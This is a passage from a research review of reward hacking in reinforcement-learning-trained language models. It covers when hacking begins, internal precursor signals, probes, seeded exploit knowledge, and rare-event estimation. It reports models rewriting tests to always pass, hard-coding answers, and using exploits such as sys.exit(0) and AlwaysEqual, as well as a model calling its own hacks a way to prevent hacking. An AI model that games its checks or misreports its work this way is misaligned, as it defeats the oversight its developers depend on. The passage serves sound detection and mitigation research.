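- **After about step 25:** it writes its own tests again, but they now only print a message such as "All tests passed", so they always succeed.

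By the end of training, Phi hacked in 99.9 percent of test problems and Llama in 78.9 percent. Hacking starts at the first step if every rewritten test counts, but after step 25 if only hacks that earn the reward count. The two measures also differ over the first ten steps, when attempts are common but falling and successes are rare.

It is doubtful that the early attempts were meant to cheat. In one published example from step 5, Phi had to decide whether two strings are one edit apart. It wrote a solution and three ordinary-looking tests, but one test wrongly treated "abc" and "abdc" as not one edit apart. A model trying to get around the tests would have had no reason to write any that could fail. Phi may have been adding a few tests to its code, as many programmers do, without having learned that its tests would replace the real ones.

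The researchers suggest that the models learned what passes by making honest attempts in the middle phase, and that this made their later hacks more effective. Their follow-up experiment gives some reason to doubt this. They limited how many correct rollouts could influence each update, with limits ranging from 50 down to 10 out of 256. With lower limits, the honest phase was shorter and successful hacks came sooner. If honest practice prepared the models to hack, reducing it should have delayed hacking, unless weaker competition from correct answers more than offset the lost practice.

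The reward alone could produce all three phases. A test that fails leaves the model with 0.5 points, while a correct solution earns 3.5, so training first discourages the model from writing tests. Occasionally the model writes a test that can't fail, which also earns 3.5, and on hard problems few rollouts earn that much with a correct solution. On a mix of easy and medium problems, Phi kept solving problems legitimately and never returned to hacking, while Llama, which solved fewer, did return to it.

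### How a higher baseline can mean a later onset

In Prime Intellect's experiments with hidden words, use of a word rose sharply sooner if the word was more common before training. This seems to conflict with Deng and colleagues' finding that a model with a higher baseline can take longer. But Prime Intellect used one model and one writing task and changed only the word, while Deng and colleagues compared different starting models. Those models also differ in how well they solve the problems, how their hacks are distributed and how easily a hack spreads.

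The two baselines also measure different things. Every story that contains the hidden word earns the bonus, whereas Deng and colleagues count attempts to exploit the `run_tests()` loophole as hacks even when they fail. A model that often writes tests it can't pass will have a high baseline, but training will discourage the habit, as it did in the first ten steps of *From Rebound to Remedy*. A model that rarely rewrites the tests but does so effectively could end up hacking more often. The count may also include honest tests, because the researchers classify a model's tests as harmful if they are strictly weaker than the full set, and a handful of sensible tests could be.

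A single average also doesn't show how hacks are distributed across problems. Suppose two models each hack in 1 percent of rollouts. The first hacks at that rate on every problem, so about 15 percent of its groups of 16 contain at least one hack that training can reinforce. The second hacks every time on one problem in a hundred and never on the others. If all its hacks succeed, every rollout in a group with hacks gets the same reward, so training doesn't reinforce them.

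The most common hacks are also not always the ones that spread. In the runs with visible examples, programs that passed the examples with a wrong method were fairly common at first and clear cases of hard-coded answers were much rarer, but hard-coded answers came to dominate. This is likely because hard-coding works on any problem with visible examples, whereas a wrong method that happens to pass one problem's examples is useless on the next. One of the problems that the simulator rated as most likely to spread hacking asks for the number of ways to colour a grid, and the model's program returned fixed answers for three grid sizes and 0 for all others.

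None of this shows which difference delayed hacking in the model with the higher baseline. To find out, researchers could recount the baseline using only hacks that earn the reward, then check whether it predicts the order in which the models start hacking.

### Planted biases in a language-model judge

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained Qwen3-4B in an environment called CHERRL, where a biased judge gives a bonus to responses with a particular feature. The starting model stayed the same, but the favoured feature varied: certain words, a warm closing tone, self-praise or a fixed three-part format. The tasks were following instructions and answering health questions.

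Onset ranged from step 68 to step 478, although the bonus was always 0.5. The researchers attribute this variation to whether the feature tends to occur in good answers. For the first 60 steps, they divided the odds of the feature among answers that scored above 0.5, excluding the bonus, by its odds among the remaining answers. A ratio above 1 means that good answers contain the feature more often than poor ones.

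| Task | Favoured feature | Odds ratio | Onset step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Warm tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |

An odds ratio of 0.53 would result if self-praise appeared in 10 percent of good answers and 17 percent of poor ones. Training the model to answer well would then reduce self-praise, and the bonus would have to outweigh that reduction. Training to answer well does not reduce a feature that is equally common in good and poor answers, and a feature that is more common in good answers spreads even without the bonus. Similarly, in the formula by Moya and colleagues, learning to give correct answers can either help or hold back the hack.

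The rank correlation between the odds ratio and onset in the table is about −0.83. With only six settings, a correlation at least that strong in the expected direction would occur by chance about one time in 34. But the study doesn't separate the odds ratio from how common each feature was at the start. The researchers cite rarity to explain why hacking never took off in two settings, and rarity may also have delayed onset in some of the others.

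The explanation also does poorly in another test. The researchers varied the bonus for two of the settings, the three-part format and the favoured words in health answers, and report that the feature with the lower odds ratio still took longer to appear. Their figures support this only for the original bonus of 0.5. At the other two bonuses, the format had the higher odds ratio but appeared later than the favoured words. With a bonus of 0.3, the ratios were 0.88 for the format and 0.79 for the words, and the features appeared at steps 316 and 133 respectively. With a bonus of 1.0, the ratios were 0.95 and 0.87, and the steps were 262 and 70. If the ratio covers only the first 30 steps, the predicted order is wrong for all three bonuses.

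A better explanation for the format's slow progress may be that it was hard for the model to produce. When asked for each feature outright, Qwen3-4B produced the format in 66 percent of 300 attempts and every other feature in at least 95 percent. In training, the favoured words in health answers rose from 20 to 60 percent in 18 steps, while the format took about 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 percent, whatever the bonus. An onset rule that waits until half of all rollouts contain the hack therefore combines the time a model needs to discover the hack with the time it needs to get good at it.

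### How much depends on the seed

Runs with the same recipe can differ in both whether and when they hack. Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the `run_tests()` loophole for 400 steps, with ten seeds per setting. The seed determines the order of the problems and the random draws during training. They classify a run as hacking once more of its rollouts exploit the loophole than solve the problem honestly. On the standard problems, of which the model could solve about 20 percent at the start, all ten runs without intervention ended up hacking. On an easier set with a starting success rate of 49 percent, only six did.

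The other four do not seem to have been merely slow. The researchers continued the runs on the easier problems to step 800, and the rate of hacking hardly changed for any seed. This is weaker evidence if the learning rate was low during the extra steps, since the training schedule lowers it over a run. Early luck may have decided the outcome, if honest answers improved in these runs before the model happened on a working hack.

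Runs that never hack distort the average onset. If four of ten runs never hack and their last step counts as their onset, extending all ten from 400 to 800 steps raises the average by 160 steps, even if behaviour doesn't change. Results are clearer when the share of runs that hack is reported separately from the onset among those that do.

In the negated-document experiment, neither of the two unseeded runs learned to hack. Given this variation between runs, that result is weak evidence that a model needs the seed. If each run had a 60 percent chance of hacking, as on the easier problems of Wong and colleagues, both would fail to hack about one time in six.

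The results of Deng and colleagues indicate roughly how many runs a fair comparison would need. Two groups of five runs with the same recipe differed in median onset by about 27 percent on average, excluding the recipe whose prediction error was exactly zero. With that much noise, a seeded group of five would have to start hacking in about half the usual time for the difference to clearly exceed chance. With 20 runs in each group, an onset about 30 percent earlier would be enough. Jose and Stastny compared four runs with five, so their experiment could reveal only a large acceleration.

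## Internal changes measured before hacking appears

Two runs with the same recipe can start hacking at very different steps, so knowing the recipe doesn't tell a developer what a particular run is about to do. Measurements taken inside the model might. Beigi and colleagues report that a score for reasoning about exploits passed its threshold about 60 steps before hacking became frequent. They call the ability behind such scores PRIME, after the initials of their paper's title. (It has nothing to do with Prime Intellect.)

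The main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, trained on 3,200 competitive programming problems. The tests allowed the same three exploits as the Anthropic design, but the prompt did not mention them.

### Three abilities and three ways to measure them

PRIME combines three abilities: judging whether a solution really does the task, predicting whether the flawed tests would accept it, and explaining how a solution could pass the tests without doing the task. A model can have all three and still be honest, like a good software tester.

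The researchers looked for these abilities in the model's written reasoning during training, in its answers to direct questions and in its activations. Two other language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the reasoning and the answers from 0 to 5 for each ability. When the researchers reduced the grades to high or low, the two models' grades matched each other in 94 percent of cases and matched human annotators' grades in 92 percent.

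The direct questions were about a fixed set of problems and finished solutions, which included honest work, hacks and ordinary failures. The model did not see the test results or its earlier reasoning.

For the activation measure, the researchers built a concept vector for each ability $k$ and layer $\ell$ from the model at step 200:

$$v_{k,\ell} = \frac{1}{|P_k|}\sum_{i \in P_k} h_\ell^{(i,200)} - \frac{1}{|N_k|}\sum_{i \in N_k} h_\ell^{(i,200)}$$

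Here $h_\ell^{(i,200)}$ is the activation for example $i$ at the last token of the question. $P_k$ is the set of examples where the model's answer scored 4 or 5, and $N_k$ is the set where it scored 0 or 1. The vector points from the average activation on low-scoring examples to the average activation on high-scoring ones. To score another checkpoint, the researchers measured how far its activations extended in that direction and averaged the results over the examples.

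The vectors captured some information about the answers. They correctly ranked 85 to 90 percent of held-out pairs, each with one high-scoring and one lower-scoring example. Vectors fitted to shuffled grades did little better than chance.

### The order in which the scores rose

The table lists the onset step for each measure. By the researchers' 25 percent rule, sustained hacking began at about step 164.

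| Ability | Activations | Direct questions | Steps from direct-question onset to sustained hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | 22 | 27 | 137 |
| Predicting the tests | 43 | 47 | 117 |
| Reasoning about an exploit | 96 | 103 | 61 |

About a third of the exploit reasoning in the model's answers to direct questions was missing from its written reasoning.

The researchers also describe how the model's assessment of its hacks changed. At step 40, it submitted an AlwaysEqual object for a sorting problem and treated this as a correct solution. By step 80, it was unsure whether this was a valid solution, and by step 140 it wrote that the object did not sort anything but would pass. On a fixed set of hacked solutions, the share it defended as correct fell from 82 percent at step 40 to 14 percent at step 200, while the share it acknowledged as wrong rose from 11 to 74 percent.

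The model's behaviour also changed before sustained hacking began. The share of its solutions that passed the full tests peaked at 49 percent near step 100 and later fell to 12 percent, while the share that passed the weak tests rose to 86 percent. Solutions that passed the weak tests but only partly satisfied the full ones became more common before outright hacks did. A developer who ran stricter tests as well might therefore have noticed a problem without looking inside the model, at about the time that exploit reasoning reached its threshold.

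### Forecasts from checkpoints that look honest

To forecast hacking, the researchers combined the three direct-question grades into one score, the share of the fixed hacked solutions on which the model earned at least a 4 for each of the three abilities. This score passed 35 percent near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began.

They then took 200 checkpoints from before onset and sorted them by combined score and current hack rate. The table gives the average hack rate 20 steps later.

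| Combined score | Under 5% hacks now | 5–15% hacks now | 15–30% hacks now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

Checkpoints that rarely hacked but had a high combined score were hacking in 37 percent of rollouts 20 steps later, compared with 25 percent for checkpoints that had a low score but already hacked in 15 to 30 percent of rollouts.

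The first column is weaker evidence than it looks, because "under 5 percent" covers a wide range of hack rates. Suppose the high-scoring checkpoints in it hacked in 4 percent of rollouts and the low-scoring ones in 0.4 percent. The steady-growth formula multiplies the odds of hacking by the same factor at every step, so growth that takes the first group to 37 percent would take the second to about 5 percent, the two figures in the table. A tenfold difference in the current hack rate could therefore produce the whole contrast.

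The other two columns are harder to explain this way. Even if the low-scoring checkpoints started at the bottom of each range and the high-scoring ones at the top, the log-odds of hacking would have had to grow roughly twice as fast in the high-scoring group. In these columns, the combined score seems to provide information that the current hack rate lacks. But hacking is already under way at a rate of 5 percent or more, so this is evidence that the score predicts how fast hacking will spread, not that it predicts whether hacking will begin.

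The score may predict hacking partly because it reflects how long the model has trained. It rises over training, so the high-scoring checkpoints probably come from later steps, and any other quantity that rises steadily would also predict more hacking. Researchers could test this by checking whether, among checkpoints from the same step in different runs, those with higher scores go on to hack sooner.

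### Removing the concept directions

If hacking depends on these abilities, interfering with them should reduce it. Beigi and colleagues chose one layer for each ability and subtracted the part of the activation that lies along its concept vector:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,\frac{v^\top h}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Doing this for all three vectors lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions or directions fitted to shuffled grades. Adding the vectors instead of subtracting them increased hacking.

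Removing the PRIME vectors barely reduced general coding ability. Accuracy on problems without an evaluator fell from 61 to 59 percent, whereas removing a direction associated with coding success lowered it to 44 percent. But removing the PRIME vectors also reduced the number of partly correct solutions that passed the weak tests, and ordinary failures rose. The vectors therefore seem to support work aimed at passing the tests in general, including some that isn't cheating.

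This experiment shows that a trained model makes some use of the directions when it hacks, but not that the directions caused hacking to begin. Chance successes could have reinforced hacking first, and the model could have come to use the directions only afterwards. A better test of the precursor hypothesis would be to remove the directions during training, from about step 100 onwards, and see whether hacking starts later than it otherwise would.

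### How far the timing can be trusted

The activation measure could not have been used to predict hacking in this run, because the researchers fitted its vectors at step 200, after hacking had taken off. They chose that checkpoint because it had the most high- and low-scoring examples. A developer could use the vectors in advance only if vectors from one run also worked in another, which the experiment didn't test. Abilities appeared in the activation scores 4 to 7 steps before they appeared in answers to direct questions. The paper gives no numerical threshold for when an ability counts as present in the activations, so a lead this small could disappear under a slightly different threshold.

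The direct questions may prompt the reasoning they are meant to detect. The question about exploits describes a mismatch between the evaluator and the task and asks the model to find the mechanism, so a model that never reasons about the evaluator while coding might do so when asked. The activation measure has the same weakness, because the researchers recorded the activations at the end of these questions and not while the model was working on a problem. Every checkpoint answered the same questions, so the differences between checkpoints do reflect a change in the model. But the change may have been in how well the model could explain an exploit on request, rather than in how often it produced one unprompted.

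Clear and specific answers also get high grades whether or not they are right. Under the grading instructions, any clear assessment of a solution's correctness earns a 4, and the judges are not allowed to consult test results. A model that confidently calls a hack correct can therefore score well for judging correctness. This seems to have happened, because the score passed its threshold at step 27 but the model still defended 82 percent of the hacked solutions at step 40.

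The order of the three abilities could then simply reflect difficulty. Saying clearly whether a program works is easier than saying what an incomplete set of tests would miss, and describing a complete exploit is harder still. Any training that made the model better at discussing code might raise the scores in that order. The combined score has less of this problem, because a model that explains how a solution passes the tests without doing the task can hardly also insist that the solution is correct.

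The choice of thresholds matters less than one might expect. The 40-step lead is based on thresholds for two different quantities, 35 percent of hacked solutions and 25 percent of rollouts. The combined score also starts at about 15 percent in an honest model, while hacking starts near zero. A more even comparison uses the step at which each measure had completed half of its total rise. Interpolating between the published values gives about step 135 for the combined score and step 172 for hacking, a lead of 37 steps. The 40-step lead shrinks to about 16 steps if it is measured to the point where hacking starts to climb, at about step 140.

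Neither figure measures lead time over the first rewarded hack. The AlwaysEqual example from step 40 passed the weak tests more than 50 steps before exploit reasoning reached its threshold on either measure. If only 0.5 percent of rollouts were hacks from then on, a run with 256 rollouts per step would have rewarded about 80 hacks by step 103. Those successes could have taught the model to reason about exploits, as the chance-success hypothesis suggests. Only the rise in the score for judging correctness clearly came before step 40, and ordinary training on coding problems might also raise that score.

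A run with the loophole closed from the beginning would show how much of the rise comes from ordinary training. Beigi and colleagues report closed-loophole results only for copies of the model from step 180, when the combined score was already about 74 percent. The score stayed above 70 percent in those copies, even in the one that almost stopped hacking under the gold reward. So while the loophole stays closed, a high score doesn't mean hacking is imminent.

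The timing also comes from a single model. The paper refers to averages over runs without giving the number of runs. For its other models it reports scores only at the end of training, where the combined score and the hack rate mostly rise together with size:

| Model | Combined score | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 10% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 62% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 78% | 65% |
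| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 82% | 48% |

The Llama model had the highest score but hacked no more than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers suggest that its safety training limited its hacking. A score that indicates imminent hacking in one model may therefore not do so in another. The lead time between the score and hacking could also change with the training recipe, as the onset of hacking did in Deng and colleagues' experiments.

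### Concept directions fitted before training

The vectors can come from a model that doesn't yet hack. *From Rebound to Remedy* took its vectors from the Phi and Llama models before any reinforcement learning, using 80 pairs of sentences written for each of three concepts: taking shortcuts, deception, and awareness of being evaluated. None of the sentences were about coding. In one pair about shortcuts, the speaker is measured by the number of support tickets closed. In one sentence the speaker decides to close tickets without fixing anything, and in the other the speaker decides to fix the underlying problem.

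The direction for a concept is the difference in activations between the two sentences of a pair, averaged over 60 pairs. The researchers checked each direction on another 20 pairs, and it classified all 20 correctly.

They then recomputed the directions in the trained models, including both those that had learned to rewrite the tests and those that had trained without access to them. The cosine similarity with the original directions was at least 0.99 in every case. A similarity of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees, so reinforcement learning had barely changed how the models represented these concepts.

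The average shortcut score, which measures how strongly a model's rollouts activate the shortcut direction, rose closely in step with the hack rate in runs where the model could rewrite the tests and stayed level in runs where it could not. Given a hack and a non-hack, the score was higher for the hack about 97 percent of the time, compared with only 51 to 57 percent for directions representing verbosity, formality and code style. The deception score rose modestly, and the score for awareness of evaluation rose in Phi but hardly at all in Llama.

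This is good evidence that the shortcut direction is related to hacking, but the researchers don't report a change along it before hacking appears. Their design makes such an early change unlikely to show up. All rollouts on a problem share the same prompt, so a score that separates them must depend on what the model wrote, and once a rollout contains a fake test, the model has already hacked. Beigi and colleagues avoid this problem by showing every checkpoint the same solutions.

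The researchers also used the shortcut score to reduce the reward of suspicious rollouts during training. In the better of two versions, the final hack rate fell from 99.9 to 24.9 percent for Phi and from 78.9 to 15.1 percent for Llama. A penalty based on a language model's reading of the rollouts lowered the rates to 31.6 percent for Phi and 23.6 percent for Llama, so most of what the internal score detected was also visible in the text.

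Removing the shortcut direction while the model generated its training rollouts worked less well. It lowered the final hack rate by 28 percentage points for Phi and 26 for Llama, close to the 26-point fall that Beigi and colleagues found when they removed their vectors. Most of the hacking remained in both small models. Either the models had other ways to reach the hack, or a single direction captures only part of what drives it.

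The stability of these directions is somewhat reassuring about the PRIME vectors, which were fitted late in training. If the PRIME vectors are equally stable, fitting them at step 100 would have given nearly the same result as fitting them at step 200. But the shortcut sentences express a general idea the models already had, whereas the PRIME vectors separate good from poor answers about code, and training may have changed what those answers depend on. Beigi and colleagues could check this by refitting the vectors at an earlier checkpoint.

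### Measures that don't need examples of hacking

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracks a model's features across checkpoints without deciding beforehand which ones matter. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each activation as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary. The paper trains a single autoencoder on activations pooled from the starting model and all later checkpoints, then freezes it and applies it to each of them. If each checkpoint had its own autoencoder, entry 500 in one dictionary would not correspond to entry 500 in the next.

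This method takes activations from the last token of an ordinary prompt, so it also avoids leading questions. It is still retrospective if the pool includes checkpoints from after hacking begins. To test whether it can give early warning, researchers could build the dictionary only from early checkpoints, or from another run.

Changes in the model's weights are another possible signal. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems with a loophole in the prompt. For each weight matrix, they calculated the main direction of the total change since the start of training and compared it at steps 20 and 80. The average similarity was about 0.8 in a clean run. In a hacking run, the average was about 0.2 lower, and the similarity in some layers fell below 0.1.

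The proxy reward in ordinary hacking runs levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps, so one checkpoint comes before the rise in hacking and the other after it. The shift could have come before hacking or resulted from it. Restricting updates to directions learned from a short period of clean training made hacking take much longer to appear, and with the tightest restriction it did not take over within 400 steps. This suggests that the direction of the updates affects when hacking begins, but showing that the shift came before hacking would require measurements every few steps before step 50.

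Some studies use "early" to mean early in a response, not early in training. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) finds that signs of a hack often appear in a model's activations before they appear in its final output. This lead is a matter of tokens, in a model that already hacks. It might help a monitor stop the response, but it isn't evidence about whether a model that doesn't yet hack will start hacking many training steps later.

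### Planting an exploit also plants what the probe looks for

Beigi and colleagues could observe their model's knowledge of the exploits growing because they hadn't taught it the exploits. A seeded model that has read thousands of documents about `sys.exit(0)` can probably already explain why a program that uses it passes the tests. Its exploit-reasoning score may therefore be high at step 0, with little room to rise before hacking begins.

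Implanted knowledge can also show up in activations. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (*Believe It or Not*, 2025) used synthetic documents to teach Llama 3.3 70B Instruct false facts, such as that cakes normally bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They separately trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to tell true general-knowledge statements from false ones. On the implanted facts, the probe usually classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most absurd claims. Stating the claim in a persuasive system prompt had a similar result, so seeding through prompts doesn't avoid this effect on activations.

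In a stricter test on a smaller Llama model, probes trained to detect implanted falsehoods caught most of them but missed the most plausible ones. Documents about test loopholes mostly describe how Python and its testing tools really behave, so a model should be even less likely to represent them differently from what it learned in pretraining.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) finds that fine-tuning a model on documents about a subject biases its internal representations towards that subject. Using fewer documents or adding unrelated text reduced the bias, but also affected how far the model adopted the implanted facts. Because of this bias, a probe for exploits might respond in a seeded model even when the model is doing something unrelated to exploits.

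A model's attitudes can also shift before reinforcement learning. The model that Jose and Stastny seeded already approved of its own hacked answers before that training began, so a rise in approval would be a poor warning of hacking in such a run.

A knowledge score could give false alarms, because a model can know about a hack without using it for a whole training run. The GPT-OSS models in the UK AI Security Institute's experiments had learned about the hacks from documents but did not take them up during training. In the main PRIME experiment, sustained hacking followed within about 20 steps once the combined score reached 55 percent. If that pattern held generally, a seeded model that scored this high at step 0 would start hacking almost at once. Nobody has measured the combined scores of the GPT-OSS models.

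An advantage of seeding is that every run can start from the same model, with the same knowledge of the exploit, so differences in that knowledge can't explain why some runs start hacking earlier. A measure that still predicts the order in which runs start hacking would have to reflect something else, such as how readily the model recalls the exploit.

### What could still change before onset

Researchers could look for such a change by recording activations while the model reads an ordinary coding problem, before it writes anything. If the model becomes more likely to recall the exploit as training proceeds, these activations might move towards the exploit direction, even if the model could explain the exploit well from the start. Document training may already have moved them, so researchers would compare each checkpoint with step 0 and with a seeded model trained in the patched environment.

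Another candidate measure is how often the model considers a hack and rejects it. A language model could check the reasoning for these rejections. A rise in rejected hacks before the first accepted one would not show up in the hack rate, but it would favour the precursor hypothesis.

When a model can use a command line, researchers can also count how often it searches for the program that grades it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares an early and a late checkpoint from reinforcement learning. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, the late checkpoint searched for the grader more often, but it was no more likely to state that it was trying to satisfy the grader or to act on what the grader would prefer. On another group of tasks, the early checkpoint stated this aim and acted on the grader's preferences more often than the late one. Because two reasonable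 measures of the same tendency can change differently, researchers should choose their main measure before they know when the run began to hack.

Questions about the model's own conduct may also be more informative than questions about the exploit. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* questioned the smaller of its Qwen models after it learned to hack under prompts that described the exploits. The model still identified the exploits as reward hacks, but described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking. A test of knowledge would have missed this rationalisation. The PRIME model changed in the opposite direction, from defending its hacks to admitting that they failed the task, so neither pattern can serve as a general warning sign. The paper also questioned the Qwen model only after training, so it isn't known whether the rationalisation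 appeared before the hacking or resulted from it.

### What seeded studies have recorded so far

Studies of seeded runs have mostly tracked mentions of hacks in the model's written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute plotted the results of its keyword search at every step. When it combined documents with prompts, mentions rose along with hacking in most models, but the institute didn't test whether mentions came first in any run.

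The language-model judge in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy* labelled only the reasoning behind confirmed hacks, so its labels can't show how the models reasoned before their first hack.

Jose and Stastny also tested checkpoints for misaligned behaviour in unrelated situations. This behaviour rose alongside hacking and stopped rising once nearly all rollouts were hacks. Beigi and colleagues found much the same timing in their unseeded model. Their combined score rose about 45 steps before misalignment and 40 steps before hacking, so misalignment and hacking began to rise at almost the same time. A test for general misalignment would not have given much warning of hacking in either experiment.

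None of these seeded studies tracked activations across checkpoints, so there is no seeded counterpart to the PRIME sequence. The UK institute has published its documents and model checkpoints, so other researchers could make a first attempt at this tracking without repeating the training.

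## Estimating the probability of a hack while it is still rare

To tell whether an internal signal rises before the first rewarded hack, researchers need to know how likely a hack is at checkpoints where it almost never appears. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that plain sampling can't distinguish a rate of $10^{-10}$ from a rate of $10^{-20}$, because both are far too low for it to detect. Drawing more samples would make lower rates detectable, but it would take a lot of compute. Measuring a rate to within about 30 percent requires roughly ten hacks, so a rate of one in a million would require about ten million attempts at every checkpoint.

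Differences between very low rates matter for training. In a run of 59,000 rollouts, the average for Deng and colleagues, a hack with a constant rate of 1 in 100,000 rollouts has a 45 percent chance of appearing at least once. At a rate of 1 in a billion, the chance is 0.006 percent. With a reliable estimate of the rate, a developer could judge whether the hack is likely to appear during training.

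### A worked example of importance sampling

Importance sampling means drawing attempts from a source that makes the rare event common, then weighting each attempt to correct for this. With a reasoning model, researchers can write the beginning of its reasoning for it and let it continue. If they make $m$ attempts, the estimated hack rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

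where $E_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ is a hack and 0 otherwise. The probability that the model would have written the prefix $y_i$ itself is $p(y_i)$, and the probability that the source of prefixes writes it is $q(y_i)$.

Suppose a model opens its reasoning with "The grader only checks the exit code" once in 100,000 attempts, and hacks in 20 percent of the attempts that begin this way. These deliberate hacks then occur in 2 of every million attempts. A second model, which supplies the prefixes, opens with the same sentence 10 percent of the time. Out of 100 of its prefixes, about ten are this sentence, and the first model hacks after about two of those. Each hack is weighted by the sentence's probability under the first model divided by its probability under the second, which is 0.00001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0001. The estimate is therefore 2 × 0.0001 ÷ 100, or 2 in a million, which matches the true rate.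 Plain sampling would need half a million attempts on average to find one such hack.

Suppose the model can also hack by accident. Half of its attempts open with "Let me start with a simple approach", and one in 5,000 of these fools the grader. Accidental hacks therefore occur in 1 in 10,000 attempts, fifty times as often as deliberate ones. But the second model produces this innocent opening only 1 percent of the time, so 100 prefixes include about one, and it almost certainly won't lead to a hack. The estimate stays near 2 in a million, although the true rate is now 102 in a million.

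An accidental hack turns up about once in 5,000 repetitions of this procedure. Its weight is 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 50, and the estimate jumps to 50 percent. The average over many repetitions is still right, so statisticians call the estimate unbiased, but nearly every estimate is about 50 times too low.

In this example, the researchers would need 500,000 attempts with borrowed prefixes to expect one accidental hack, compared with 10,000 ordinary attempts. Importance sampling can therefore be worse than plain sampling if the prefixes favour the wrong kind of hack. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that the number of samples needed is generally about $e^{D}$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the sampling distribution matches the distribution of interest (here, the model's own hacks). Their rule gives about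 380,000 samples for this example.

### Borrowing the reasoning of a donor model

In *reward hacking indicators*, EleutherAI used importance sampling to measure rare hacks in GPT-OSS-20b while the model was learning to hack. The model learned by supervised fine-tuning on finished exploits, not by reinforcement learning, so the study tests the measurement method but can't show when hacking would begin in a model trained on reward. EleutherAI chose fine-tuning because it allowed more experiments, gave a more predictable learning curve, and avoided the persistent trouble its reinforcement-learning software had with GPT-OSS.

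The experiment used about 1,200 hinted coding problems. They were an expanded version of the set from the group's attempts at reinforcement learning, which had 26 exploit types. Each problem has one checker that is vulnerable to a single exploit and another that is secure. One vulnerable checker skips every test if the code contains a certain phrase, and another leaves the expected answers in a variable that the program can look up. The hints are disguised, for example as a debug trace or a note on evaluation. The group kept only problems that DeepSeek V3 had failed to solve.

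The group saved 15 checkpoints at logarithmic intervals, close together early in training and far apart later, and evaluated eight of them. The methods section lists checkpoint steps from 1 to 282, but the results section numbers them from 1 to 228. The write-up also gives two different accounts of which exploits the model trained on. This discrepancy affects claims about new exploits, but not the comparison of estimated rates with measured ones.

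To get prefixes, the group developed a method it calls reasoning interpolation. It fine-tuned another copy of GPT-OSS-20b, the donor, on coding questions followed by exploits, with no reasoning in between. It then let the donor reason before answering the same questions. The donor still produced a working exploit in about 34 percent of cases, and its reasoning usually made the intention clear. The group gave the opening words of this reasoning to the model under study, the subject, which wrote the rest. The fine-tuning had not trained the reasoning directly, so the group expected the donor's reasoning to remain natural to the subject while leading towards an exploit.

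The table compares these prefixes with two alternatives at the first checkpoint.

| Source of prefixes | Log-probability of first 5 words | Exploit rate after 5 words | Exploit rate after 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor copy of GPT-OSS-20b | −15.8 | 4.1% | 18.6% |
| Donor based on Qwen 3 8B | −44.5 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted | −28.8 | 0.5% | 0.9% |

A log-probability of −15.8 means the subject would write those words about once in 7 million attempts, while −28.8 means about once in 3 trillion. The donor's prefixes were therefore both the most likely to be written by the subject and the most likely to lead to an exploit.

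### Estimated rates against measured ones

To check the estimates, the group also measured the exploit rate by plain sampling, with 64 attempts per problem at the first five checkpoints and three per problem at the rest.

| Checkpoint | Estimated rate | Measured rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% (3.0e-9) | 0.029% (2.9e-4) | 97,000 times too low |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% | 60 times too low |
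| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% | 90,000 times too low |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% | 35 times too low |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% | 5.5 times too low |
| 76 | 140% | 35% | 4 times too high |
| 100 | 110% | 44% | 2.5 times too high |
| 228 | 110% | 61% | 1.8 times too high |

The measured rate at checkpoint 1 is imprecise because it is based on two hacks in about 10,000 attempts. But even the lowest true rate reasonably consistent with that result, about 1 in 40,000, is 8,000 times the estimate.

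The early estimates also rest on only one to ten successes per checkpoint, with widely varying weights. From checkpoint 6 to checkpoint 15, the estimate fell by a factor of 1,000 while the measured rate rose by half. The last three estimates are above 100 percent, which is impossible for a probability, because the formula averages weights and does not cap the average at 1. By the time the estimates were within a factor of six of the measured rate, about one ordinary attempt in 15 was a hack, so there was little need for importance sampling.

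The direction of the early errors also matters. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) notes that an underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate causes false alarms or wasted effort. A developer who trusted the estimate at checkpoint 1 would have expected no hacks in 59,000 rollouts, but the measured rate implies about 17.

The estimates looked better for the four exploit types that plain sampling first detected at checkpoint 25. At that checkpoint, the estimate was 0.081 percent and the measured rate was 0.099 percent. However, the measured rate is based on only about four hacks, and the estimates for earlier checkpoints can't be checked because they have no measured rate to compare with.

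### Forecasting which exploits would spread

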